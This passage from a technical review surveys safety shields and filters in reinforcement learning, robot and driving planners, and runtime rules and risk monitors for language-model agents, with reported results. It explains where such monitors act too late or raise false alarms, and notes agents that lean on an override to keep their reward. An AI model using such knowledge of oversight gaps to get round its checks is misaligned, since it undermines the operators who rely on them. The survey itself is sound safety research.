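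The penalty for blocked actions recovered less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this penalty is harder to learn from than a crash, because the shield often penalizes a move whose bad consequence would come several moves later. The shield prevents the crash that would make the reason clear.

With the shield on, however, all four agents did about equally well. The agent trained without a shield won 913 games and the best shield-trained agent won 925, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent trained without a shield had already learned to avoid most of the situations that would trigger it.

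The docking agents trained without a penalty had no such preparation. When Hamilton and colleagues switched on the RTA, these agents succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 92% for agents that had trained with it. Some of that difference may be because they learned the task less well, since they also docked less often without RTA than any other group that learned to dock. But the two studies together suggest that adding a shield later does little harm if the planner has already learned about the danger from its reward.

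Könighofer and colleagues give one result for each training method, without a range across repeated training runs. The drop from 870 to 698 is too large to be due to chance in the test games, but another training run might produce a different gap. They advise keeping the shield on after training, even for agents that trained without one.

### Training for a shield that will go away

Some shields depend on resources available only during training, such as a powerful computer that simulates every proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces an algorithm called SAILR for this case. It protects the agent during training and aims to produce a policy that is safe without the shield.

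SAILR needs a backup policy, such as one that brakes to a stop. When the agent proposes an action, the algorithm estimates the risk of failure if the system takes that action and then switches to the backup, and the risk if the backup takes over immediately. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a set amount, the backup takes over.

SAILR differs from ordinary shielded training mainly in what the agent learns from an override. In SAILR's training data, the episode ends at the override with a penalty, and the agent gets no credit for anything that happens afterwards, even if the backup brings the robot to safety. The docking agents could speed toward the target, let the RTA brake, and still collect the reward for docking, which they would lose under SAILR.

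In the earlier doorway example, this approach treats going through an occupied doorway as the end of the trip, with a penalty of, say, 1. Turning back still leads to a return of 2, so the robot learns to do so by itself. It therefore values the short route correctly at 4 and chooses the long one for 6. Its policy anticipates the blocked doorway, and the robot would still avoid going through if someone later removed the rule.

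Wagener and colleagues prove a version of this for general MDPs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's policy π comes within ε of the best return in the modified problem. For any comparison policy π*, the informal statement of their result is

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε and F(π) ≤ F(μ) + ε.

Here V is the return in the original problem without the rule, and P is the probability that the rule would override π* at some point. F is the discounted probability of failure, and μ is the backup policy. The learned policy is therefore almost as safe as the backup, but may get a lower return than the best policy if that policy takes risks the rule would reject. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the rule would override the best policy on 1% of runs, SAILR could lose up to 2 points of return.

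The proof holds only if the agent always has some action that doesn't trigger the rule. Otherwise, a policy may accept the penalty because earlier rewards outweigh it. In an example from Wagener and colleagues, an agent can earn a reward of 1 by moving to a state where every action triggers the rule. With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward for moving there is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, compared with 0 elsewhere. The agent therefore moves there, and without the rule it fails every time.

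The experiments tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One had to follow a circle at high speed while staying inside a region narrower than the circle. The other was a half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that had to keep part of its body within a height range. For each method, ten agents trained for 500 rounds on the circle task and eight trained for 1,250 rounds on the half-cheetah task, with batches of 4,000 steps.

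SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than a Lagrangian method, a variant of that method with a learned safety check, and CPO. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations, and its return without the rule was comparable to CPO's. On the circle, SAILR also had better returns and safety after training than the three alternatives.

In one half-cheetah test, how far ahead the safety rule predicted affected whether the agent learned to act safely. A simple rule predicted only the next height and intervened if it fell outside a slightly narrowed range. This prevented every violation during training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Policies trained with a more elaborate rule, which optimized a plan 16 steps ahead, remained safe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule often intervened when the agent had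 no acceptable action left. In such a state, the penalty for triggering the rule can't teach the agent what to do instead.

Depending on the version, SAILR used a simulator of the robot or a network trained in advance on 10 million examples, neither of which the other methods had. Each half-cheetah run with the elaborate rule took 24 hours on a 64-core server. The researchers also counted coming close to the unsafe region as a partial failure, so that the rule fired earlier. When they removed this margin on the circle task, only the version with an exact simulator both trained safely and performed well afterwards. Without the margin, the version whose simulator assumed half the robot's true mass accumulated violations, and its returns got worse.

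### Action aliasing

In most of the more recent work on safety filters, the episode continues after an override. The agent is therefore subject to the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action.

Suppose a robot chooses a speed and the filter caps it at 1 metre per second. The reward for an executed speed v is −(v − 0.6)², so the best speed is 0.6. The filter reduces proposals of 1.2, 2 and 5 to 1, so each earns a reward of −0.16. A learner that proposes 2 and tries slightly higher and lower speeds gets the same reward each time, so it has no information that would lead it toward 0.6.

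Many algorithms for continuous actions train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each action, then change the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. Outside the safe set, an accurate critic's estimate stays constant along the direction of the filter's correction, so the policy stops improving in that direction. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic".

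A simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, illustrates this in a single fixed state. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action in 50 updates. With the filter in the environment, it never reached the safe set in the same number of updates. The filter corrected the policy's final proposal, but the executed action was still not the best one available. A somewhat inaccurate critic may help here, because its errors can create a slope where the true value is flat.

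If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy, the critic only has to evaluate safe actions, but the learning signal must pass backward through the filter. Changing the proposal from 2 to 2.1 doesn't change the executed speed, so the signal is multiplied by zero. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, this arrangement could still match or outperform a filter in the environment when suitable remedies were used. For algorithms such as A2C, which use random policies and estimate only the value of states, both arrangements produce exactly the same updates.

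Aliasing may also explain why a learner comes to depend on the filter. Suppose the reward in the speed example keeps rising with speed. The best executed speed is then 1, and any proposal of 1 or more is optimal with the filter on. The learner may settle on proposing 1 or 5, since both earn the highest possible return and cause no violations while the filter is on. If someone removes the filter, only the policy that proposes 5 violates the constraint. The separation theorem shows that training under a perfect filter need not lower the best safe return, but it doesn't distinguish between these two policies.

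### What penalties for overrides do

Markgraf and colleagues give a common form of the penalty for corrections, in which u is the proposed action, φ(u) the executed one and w a weight:

h = w ‖u − φ(u)‖².

In the speed example with w = 0.1, proposing 2 brings a penalty of 0.1 and proposing 1.5 a penalty of only 0.025, so the learner now has a reason to lower its proposal toward 1. Below 1, the task reward moves the proposal to 0.6. If the reward instead keeps rising with speed, the penalty makes proposing 1 better than proposing 5, so the policy no longer needs the filter to slow it down.

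A fixed penalty for every override makes 1.2, 2 and 5 worse than any safe speed, but equally bad, so the critic's estimate is still flat between them. A learner discovers that safe speeds are better only if some of its proposals fall below 1. According to Markgraf and colleagues, an earlier study by two of them found that agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with fixed penalties or none. They add that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed this in 2025 with physical quadrotors. Hamilton and colleagues gave their docking agents a fixed penalty for overrides, which may be another reason why some of the agents kept triggering the RTA.

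The squared penalty has its own weakness. It is only 0.001 at a proposal of 1.1 and shrinks further as the proposal approaches 1, so a policy may keep making slightly unsafe proposals that the filter corrects. This matters little with the filter on, but without it the robot would regularly go a little too fast.

Penalties also affect earlier decisions. Markgraf and colleagues write the value of an action as its expected task reward minus the override penalties the agent expects from then on. The penalty works much like a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ in a constrained MDP, and can steer the agent away from routes with many later corrections. The policy then partly internalizes the trigger-time constraint, although the filter still protects against the policy's mistakes.

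The size of the penalty is hard to choose. When Wagener and colleagues increased it for the half-cheetah, the agents learned to be safe sooner and were safer without the rule, but earned less reward. An agent that explores at random near the boundary will sometimes cross it, so a large penalty gives the agent a reason to stay further away than safety requires.

### Filtered learning in Safety Gymnasium

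Oh and colleagues tested their separation theorem in Safety Gymnasium with a simulated car that has two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving faster along a circle, also inside a wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counts as a violation.

Oh and colleagues trained SAC agents with two kinds of filter. The rollout filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come almost to a stop. The value-based filter instead used a neural network to estimate whether the car could stay safe. For comparison, they also trained SAC agents without a filter, whose episodes ended after a violation, and agents with CPO, which limits expected cost. They ran each method with five random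 seeds, and the main comparison used 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None in either task | About the same as plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO | About the same as plain SAC | About the same as plain SAC |
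| Plain SAC | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | High | Below the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower within the budget | Very low within the budget |

When Oh and colleagues trained CPO for longer, it matched the other methods on Goal. On Circle, it caught up with plain SAC but not with the rollout filter. The rollout filter also sped up learning on Circle, where the fast driving that earns reward often leads an unprotected agent into the wall and ends the episode, while a filtered agent keeps collecting useful experience. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter affects learning less.

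The comparison with plain SAC is more convincing than the one with CPO, because the task policies used the same algorithm and network. In that comparison, the filter removed all violations without reducing the final return. CPO's slow progress is weaker evidence about filters, because plain SAC also had no filter and still converged within the budget.

Such comparisons are worth checking closely. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning, they found that in some of them the proposed method had easier starting conditions or more careful tuning than its competitors. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

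Some differences between the methods in Safety Gymnasium also favour the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy beforehand for 2 million steps, which is 20 times the number of training steps used for Goal and 13 times the number used for Circle. This policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, so it almost certainly had failures that are not included in the violation counts. CPO used two layers of 64 neurons, while the SAC policies used two layers of 256. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations, but ran CPO as released.

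The head start in training is less of an objection if many policies can share one filter. Oh and colleagues can reuse the fallback policy for new tasks as long as the car and the definition of failure stay the same. The rollout filter also needs a simulator accurate enough to predict 100 steps of driving, which they had because the car itself was simulated.

Oh and colleagues report no test with the filter off, so their results can't show whether the policies came to depend on it. They recommend deploying each policy with the filter it trained with. If that is done, a dependent policy would cause violations only if the filter failed or someone replaced it with a weaker one.

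## Robot and driving experiments: planners that foresee their safety override

Robot researchers have tried four remedies for planners that fail to anticipate their safety override. They let the planner model the override, train the policy with the override in place, teach the policy to recover after an override, or redesign the override so that it disturbs the plan less. Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of modelling the override.

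### A planner that models its own shield

A simulated car wants to overtake a human driver whose intentions it does not know. At each step, SHARP looks for the policy π with the lowest expected cost

E[ Σ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) + ℓ_F(x_N) ],

where x is the joint state of the two vehicles, u is the car's executed action, ℓ is the cost of one step and ℓ_F is the cost of the final state. An ordinary planner assumes that the car will execute whatever π proposes. SHARP adds the constraint

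uₖ = shield(xₖ, π(xₖ, bₖ)),

where bₖ is the planner's estimate of the driver's intentions at step k. If a proposed action would trigger the shield in some imagined future, the planner uses the emergency manoeuvre there and counts its cost.

The model of the driver gives each human action h a probability proportional to exp(β Q(x, h)). Q measures how well the action suits the driver's intended lane, and β measures how reliably the driver acts on that intention. The planner updates its estimates of the intended lane and β after every observed action. It can also account for the fact that it will have more information in a few seconds, so staying behind for now may be worthwhile.

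Hu and colleagues cannot solve this problem exactly, because the possible futures multiply too quickly. With five human actions and four combinations of intention and reliability at each step, ten steps already produce 20¹⁰ futures, or about 10 trillion. SHARP instead builds a scenario tree with at most 70 nodes:

1. Simulate one future in which the driver always takes the likeliest action. Wherever the shield would fire, mark the node and continue with the emergency manoeuvre.
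2. Go back to an early node, try several other human actions, and add the future that differs most from those already in the tree. Repeat until the tree is full.
3. Choose the car's actions for the whole tree at once, weighting each future by its probability. At the marked nodes, a linear approximation replaces the shield, so the problem becomes a quadratic program.
4. Execute the first action, observe the driver and start again.

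SHARP gives priority to distinct futures because they tend to involve different overrides, whereas earlier methods added the most probable futures. For costs beyond the end of the tree, it uses a table that Hu and colleagues computed in advance with the shield included. They assumed in this computation that all uncertainty about the driver disappears after one step, which is too optimistic. They also tested a simpler planner that uses only this table.

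### Avoiding collisions and avoiding overrides

Hu and colleagues compared these planners with two others that predicted the driver in the same way. One had no safety terms, and the other penalized predicted collisions, with the penalty tuned by grid search. The same shield protected every planner, so the comparison measured performance. One scenario was overtaking on a highway, and the other was an intersection where the human might stop, go straight or turn right. Each used 50 human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic.

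In the overtaking tests, both versions of SHARP had lower costs and spent fewer time steps under the shield than the planner that penalized collisions. The paper shows the override frequencies only as box plots, without values. It reports an average improvement of at least 16% in every scenario over "the state-of-the-art SMPC baseline" (stochastic model predictive control). That phrase best fits the planner without safety terms, which is also the reference for the cost plots, so the gain over the planner that penalized collisions is probably smaller than 16%.

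Being aware of safety was not enough because the penalty applies only to collisions, while the shield acts before they happen. In the overtaking example, the vehicles count as colliding when they are less than 5.5 metres apart lengthwise and less than 2 metres apart sideways. The shield has to act earlier to keep the car safe whatever the other driver does. If the car passes with a sideways gap of 3 metres, there is no collision, but the shield may already have to steer it away in case the other driver swerves. A plan can therefore avoid every predicted collision and still trigger the shield repeatedly.

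In one run, the driver was about to move into the right lane. The tree-based planner predicted this, followed in the left lane without triggering the shield, and overtook when a gap opened. The planner that used only the table also triggered few overrides, but it drove more cautiously. The planner with the collision penalty triggered more overrides and made slower progress.

The recorded drivers could not react to the simulated car, which favors SHARP because its driver model also assumes that the human does not react. Hu and colleagues therefore ran 50 more overtaking trials with a simulated driver who responded to traffic and sometimes changed lanes at random. SHARP still did better than the planner with the collision penalty. All the tests were simulations with one other vehicle, and the planner had exact data on that vehicle's position and past actions.

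### Finding out what the driver will do

Hu, Isele, Bae and Fisac combined shielding-aware planning with dual control in 2024. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes dual control as actively reducing uncertainty while carrying out a task. SHARP learns from what the driver does, but it assumes its own driving has no effect on the driver, so it has no reason to test the driver's reactions. A dual-control planner might move slightly towards the other lane to see whether the driver makes room before committing to a manoeuvre that could trigger the shield. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) had already presented a dual-control method for robots around people.

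Planning for reactions takes more computation. To limit this, *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) considers several reactions at each of the first few steps and then continues each future along a single path. Exploration can also waste time. Naveed and colleagues note that most methods reward exploration with a weight that the designer has to tune, whereas theirs explores only if it can verify that doing so improves the mission without compromising safety.

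A planner can also use the shield's estimate of safety. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) plans with a diffusion model, which refines random commands step by step into a plan. It also computes a function that is negative wherever another driver could force a collision. The shield uses this function to correct commands, and the planner uses it to penalize plans that enter such states. This penalty matches the shield's boundary much better than a distance penalty does, but it does not penalize the emergency manoeuvre itself.

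Yang and colleagues simulated 100 U-turns in front of two vehicles that might yield, ignore the car or accelerate to block it:

| Planner | Completed | Collided | Time to complete | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with distance penalty, no shield | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 0.41 s |
| Conventional optimization with collision constraints | 0% | 0% | – | 0.38 s |
| Random sampling with the same safety function and a shield | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s | 0.24 s |
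| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 0.78 s |

No test combined the diffusion planner with the shield but without the safety penalty, so these results do not show how much the planner gained from foresight. The sampling planner also used the safety function, so its slower turns may come from the way it searches. DualShield is also currently too slow for real driving, because each plan takes almost 0.8 seconds and commands are 0.1 seconds apart.

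### Training with the filter in place

A planner can model the safety override only if it searches through predicted futures. Many robots instead run a neural network that maps observations directly to actions, and such a network can adapt to a safety filter only through training.

Wu and colleagues tested this in a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot wins by reaching the opponent's line first and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force such failures, then trained the players with the filter on.

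They also extended the separation theorem to games. If both players have perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the same play is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe strategies. This is because a perfect filter leaves safe strategies unchanged, so a player with a better safe strategy could already have used it in the filtered game.

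For comparison, Wu and colleagues used four common methods to train policies without the filter, then tested each without the filter and with it added after training. They trained every method with five random seeds, and each played 31,200 simulated games against the others. The table gives the win rates in the touchdown race and in a second game, where one robot attacks a line and the other defends it until time runs out.

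| Training | Race, filter off | Race, filter on | Attack and defence, filter off | Attack and defence, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Lagrangian method | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the race, adding the filter increased the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the attack game, it lowered three of the four win rates. The policy whose training episodes had ended at violations saw its win rate fall by 22 points, while about 70% of its games were free of violations with or without the filter. Wu and colleagues explain that the unprepared policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter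 intervened often. These results are strong evidence that adding a filter at deployment can reduce performance.

It is less clear how much of the 76.5% comes from adapting to overrides. The filter also protected the learner from failures during training, which left more time to learn tactics, and the filter itself had needed extra training. Policies trained with the filter still committed a violation in 10% of races.

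On hardware, a robot played ten rounds in each role against a human. The policy trained with the filter scored in seven rounds and defended successfully in seven, while the best alternative scored in five and defended successfully in six. These differences could easily be due to chance. The alternatives also ran without the filter.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of training through the filter more cleanly. In a simulated driving task, their policy had an average return of 19.2 and no violations. When they trained the policy without the filter's effects but still deployed it with the filter, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of episodes became unsafe. A new policy trained through the finished filter reached 18.5, so designers may be able to reuse a filter for another policy.

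Zhang and colleagues' humanoid experiment shows that training with the filter is not always necessary. A simulated robot with 29 joints had to walk near protected zones. Their policy stayed out of the zones in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered robot, which stayed out in only 80% of episodes. But a walking policy that had never trained with a filter did almost as well when paired with a simpler one. It stayed out in 99.71% of episodes and also kept 97% of the return. The simpler filter changed the requested walking speed and direction before they reached the policy, so an override was just another walking command, which the policy could already follow. The researchers also pushed a real humanoid near boxes that represented a person, but they report no success rates for those trials.

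### Using the filter as a teacher

Designers can also use a filter during training and then remove it. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) train a network to copy an expert racing controller. After each step that brings the network closer to the expert, several safety steps move its actions towards the nearest actions the filter would accept. The filter recomputes these targets before every safety step.

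The more common method adds a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation objective. Cao and Borrelli show that with a squared penalty of weight λ, the remaining violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ but does not reach zero if imitating the expert pulls the network's actions outside the safe set. In theory, alternating imitation steps with safety steps avoids this compromise between imitation and safety, if the safety steps reliably bring the network's actions closer to the safe set.

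They tested the finished networks without a filter on a simulated track:

| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter on | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Network that copies the expert | 15% | 5.144 s |
| Network that copies the filtered expert | 7% | 5.189 s |
| Network with the best penalty weight | 6% | 5.136 s |
| Network with alternating steps | 1% | 5.139 s |

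The filter slowed the expert by less than 1%, so there was little performance to recover in this task. The main gain was in safety without a filter, and it came largely from the training data, because the expert also labelled states that the network reached while driving, and a safer network reached safer states. When Cao and Borrelli trained ordinary copies on data from a run with alternating steps, 4% of episodes had a violation, compared with 31% for copies trained on data from an ordinary run.

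Their theory covers only the states in the training data, and its conditions did not hold in the racing task, so they still recommend a filter as a fallback. They did not test the method on hardware.

### Recovering after an override

An override can also cause problems after it ends, because it can leave the robot in a situation its policy was not trained on. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn from human demonstrations. If nearly all the demonstrations follow the same direct path, a safety filter that pushes the arm off this path can leave the model unable to continue.

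Huang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed and made them more varied. In one version, the demonstrator completed the task along curved or sideways paths with no obstacle present. In the other, an obstacle blocked the direct path and the demonstrator went over it, to its left or to its right. The researchers then tested a real robot arm 20 times in each setting, always with an obstacle in the way. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5:

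| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge into basket | π0.5, close drawer | GR00T, sponge into basket | GR00T, close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | On | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | On | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but it could also make the robot fail at its task. With ordinary demonstrations, π0.5 closed the drawer in 45% of attempts when collisions were allowed and in 5% with the filter on. Varied demonstrations more than made up for this loss, and they helped even when the variety came from a different task. When half of the demonstrations showed ways around an obstacle in the sponge task and half showed ordinary drawer closing, success at closing the drawer rose from 5% to 65%.

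The filter was still needed after training on varied demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 collided in 20% to 35% of attempts at the sponge task with familiar obstacles and in 50% to 65% with unfamiliar ones. The ordinary policy always collided, so the varied demonstrations probably also helped the arm avoid some obstacles before the filter had to act.

### Overrides that keep the robot on its path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keep the robot in familiar positions by changing the override. Their policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time, and the override can slow or stop the arm along the planned path but cannot push it off that path. The override repeatedly checks that the arm could still brake in time, given how fast people can move, and starts braking when the check fails. They also left the arm's speed out of the policy's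 inputs so that braking would not give the policy unfamiliar data.

In one test of the path-braking filter, a real robot arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took away green ones. The arm succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts, compared with 43% with a barrier-function filter, which pushed it away from the person and often into positions it could not recover from. Without a filter, the arm succeeded in 77% of attempts but violated the safety limits in every attempt. Across all the hardware tests, which also included feeding and taking blocks from a hand, average success was 80% with path braking and 79% without a filter. The measured feeding trials used a printed face.

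The doorway example shows why a gentler override helps. If an override costs c and happens with probability p, the short route is worth 8 − pc, so an unaware planner loses

max(0, pc − 2)

compared with the best choice. With c = 8 and p = 0.5, it loses 2. If the robot can instead wait for the person to pass at a cost of 1, it loses nothing, however often the doorway is occupied. A cheap enough override makes anticipation unnecessary.

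But waiting helps only if the obstacle moves, so the robot at the barred door would stand still forever. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to later work. In every test by Huang and colleagues, obstacles blocked the direct path, so an arm that could only brake would never have finished.

Other researchers make the override more gradual. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, execute a mixture of the policy's action and a safe one:

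executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action.

The weight λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the safety margin shrinks, so the correction starts before the robot reaches the boundary. The mixture keeps some of the learning signal that a full override removes, and it reduces random exploration near danger. At λ = 0.5, the variance of the executed action is a quarter of the policy's. Cao and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a physical cart that balances a pole.

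However, a mixture of two actions is not always safe. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the safe controller steers right, averaging the two actions may lead straight into it. The formula for λ assumes that safety changes roughly linearly between the two actions, which is false in this case, so the design still needs a hard override as a backup.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Example | Needed in advance | Computing cost | Tested on hardware |
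|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model the override | Hu and colleagues | The shield's rule, a model of both vehicles and a model of the driver | About 60 milliseconds per plan on a laptop, plus a cost table computed beforehand | No |
| Train with the filter on | Wu and colleagues | A simulator and a trained filter | 5,000 training rounds in 8,192 parallel simulations, then 50 decisions per second on the robot | Yes |
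| Train with the filter as a teacher | Cao and Borrelli | An expert, a filter and a model of the car | Up to eight safety steps after each imitation step, but no filter at run time | No |
| Train for recovery | Huang and colleagues | The directions in which an override may push the robot, and 150 varied demonstrations per task | Little beyond ordinary training and the filter itself | Yes |
| Redesign the override | Römer and colleagues | The planned path and limits on how fast people can move | 0.2 milliseconds per safety check and about 5 per new path | Yes |

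If an operator changes the filter, Hu and colleagues' planner would need a new cost table and a new model of the shield, and a policy trained with the old filter may need retraining. Huang and colleagues' obstacle-free demonstrations should remain useful because they don't depend on a particular filter.

Modelling the override and training with it can make a robot choose a different route before anything goes wrong. Recovery training and gentler overrides mainly reduce the damage once the filter has acted, so they suit situations the robot could not have predicted. None of these experiments compares all four remedies on the same robot, but a designer could combine them. For example, an arm could brake for a passing hand and use varied demonstrations to get around a stationary box.

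## Tests of language-model agents: runtime rules, early warnings and trained-in rules

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, cancel a booking or move a robot's arm. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software then runs the call. Designers can put a trigger-time constraint between these two steps, much as a shield sits between a robot's policy and its motors. But the agent can read about the constraint in its instructions or in an explanation after an override, so it has more ways than most robots to learn about it.

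### A rule for the next action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give designers a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their examples concerns a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Response: ask the user to approve the transfer.

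The software allows a transfer to Bob if he is the user's son, but pauses and asks for confirmation if he is a new colleague. A rule can also stop the task, trigger a fixed action, or send the model a message identifying the rule it broke and let it choose again.

When the trigger is an action, the check needs only the current state and the proposed action. These rules are quick to run and easy to read, but they act late. In one household test, the agent was told to pour water onto a laptop. It planned to find a mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The rule triggers on pouring, so the agent carries out four pointless steps before the software stops the fifth.

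With rules like this switched on, the household agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. It completed 54.26% of safe tasks, compared with 58.62% without the rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so the test measures how well the rules stop hazards that someone has already thought of. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules from a few examples, they caught about 71% of the hazardous cases.

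Some newer rule languages also let rules check what happened earlier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents one in which a rule can depend on the chain of events that led to a proposed action, even if several agents were involved. Such a rule still doesn't predict what the agent will do next.

### The unattended stove

The stove example requires such a prediction. Each of the household agent's actions is allowed on its own, and the agent breaks the ten-minute limit only if its errand takes too long. A single-step rule that triggers after ten minutes comes too late, and one against leaving the kitchen while the stove is on also blocks a one-minute trip to the pantry. A better rule would compare the time left with the time needed to walk back, much as a shield works out which states still have a safe way forward. But this requires a model of the house and the errand,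 which the designer of a general-purpose agent may not have.

### Learning the risk from past runs

ProbGuard, the monitor that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use for the stove, learns a rough model from the agent's earlier runs. It works in four steps:

1. Describe each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For the stove, these are whether it is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state.
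2. Record the agent at work and count how often each abstract state follows each other one. This gives a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next 31 times, a probability of about 17%. The method normally adds 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.
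3. For each abstract state, compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from there.
4. While the agent works, look up the probability for its current state and intervene if it is below a threshold θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

For example, suppose an agent that is cooking goes on to finish and turn off the stove 80% of the time, and leaves on an errand 20% of the time. From the errand, it gets back in time in 70% of cases and stays away too long in the other 30%. If k is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and e the probability from the errand, then

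k = 0.8 + 0.2e and e = 0.7k,

so k is about 0.93 and e about 0.65. With θ = 0.9, the monitor lets the agent cook and intervenes as soon as it leaves, when it can still turn back. With θ = 0.5, the monitor does nothing until the violation.

Risk passes backward through this chain as value does in the Bellman equation, but without a maximum over actions. The chain describes what the agent usually does, which may be much worse than the best it could do. A careless agent and a careful one would therefore get different probabilities in the same kitchen.

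The three questions in the stove example are also too coarse. They put an agent that has been away for one minute in the same abstract state as one that has been away for nine, so the monitor gives both the same chance of staying safe. A designer could add a question about whether five minutes have passed. For traffic rules, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the state. Once a car has a yellow light and a stop line ahead, it has ten seconds to stop, and each tenth of a second is a separate state.

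### Early warnings on the road and in the house

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten control code and contains no language model. They used seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and learned each chain from 30 runs. With θ = 0.3, the monitor warned of every violation, up to 15.84 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms in safe runs. But three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, including one at only 0.01 seconds.

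With stricter thresholds, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead. That figure is for θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100%, so an operator could not use a warning to tell whether the car was in danger. At θ = 0.5, the rate was still 75%.

The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini. When the estimated risk was too high, the monitor either halted the agent or re-prompted it. To re-prompt, the monitor added the rule, the current state and the reason for the warning to the prompt and let the model choose again.

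| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Re-prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept less than a fifth of the baseline completion. Halting at θ = 0.3 is the fairer comparison, because it allowed about as many completed tasks as re-prompting. Halting at that threshold left about twice as much unsafe behaviour as re-prompting did, so re-prompting worked better in this comparison.

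Without a monitor, the two percentages add up to 100%, which suggests that each run counted as either unsafe or completed. If so, the agent avoided the hazard but didn't finish the task in about 38% of the re-prompted runs.

The monitor provides the foresight in this system. Its alert comes early enough that the agent can change its next step, but the agent may still not have planned for it. Because the alert doesn't change the model's weights, the agent may start the same task again later and need the same alert.

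The probabilities are also rough. The researchers used 30 runs per task, but for the household tasks they would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 to guarantee accuracy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

### When blocking an action helps the task

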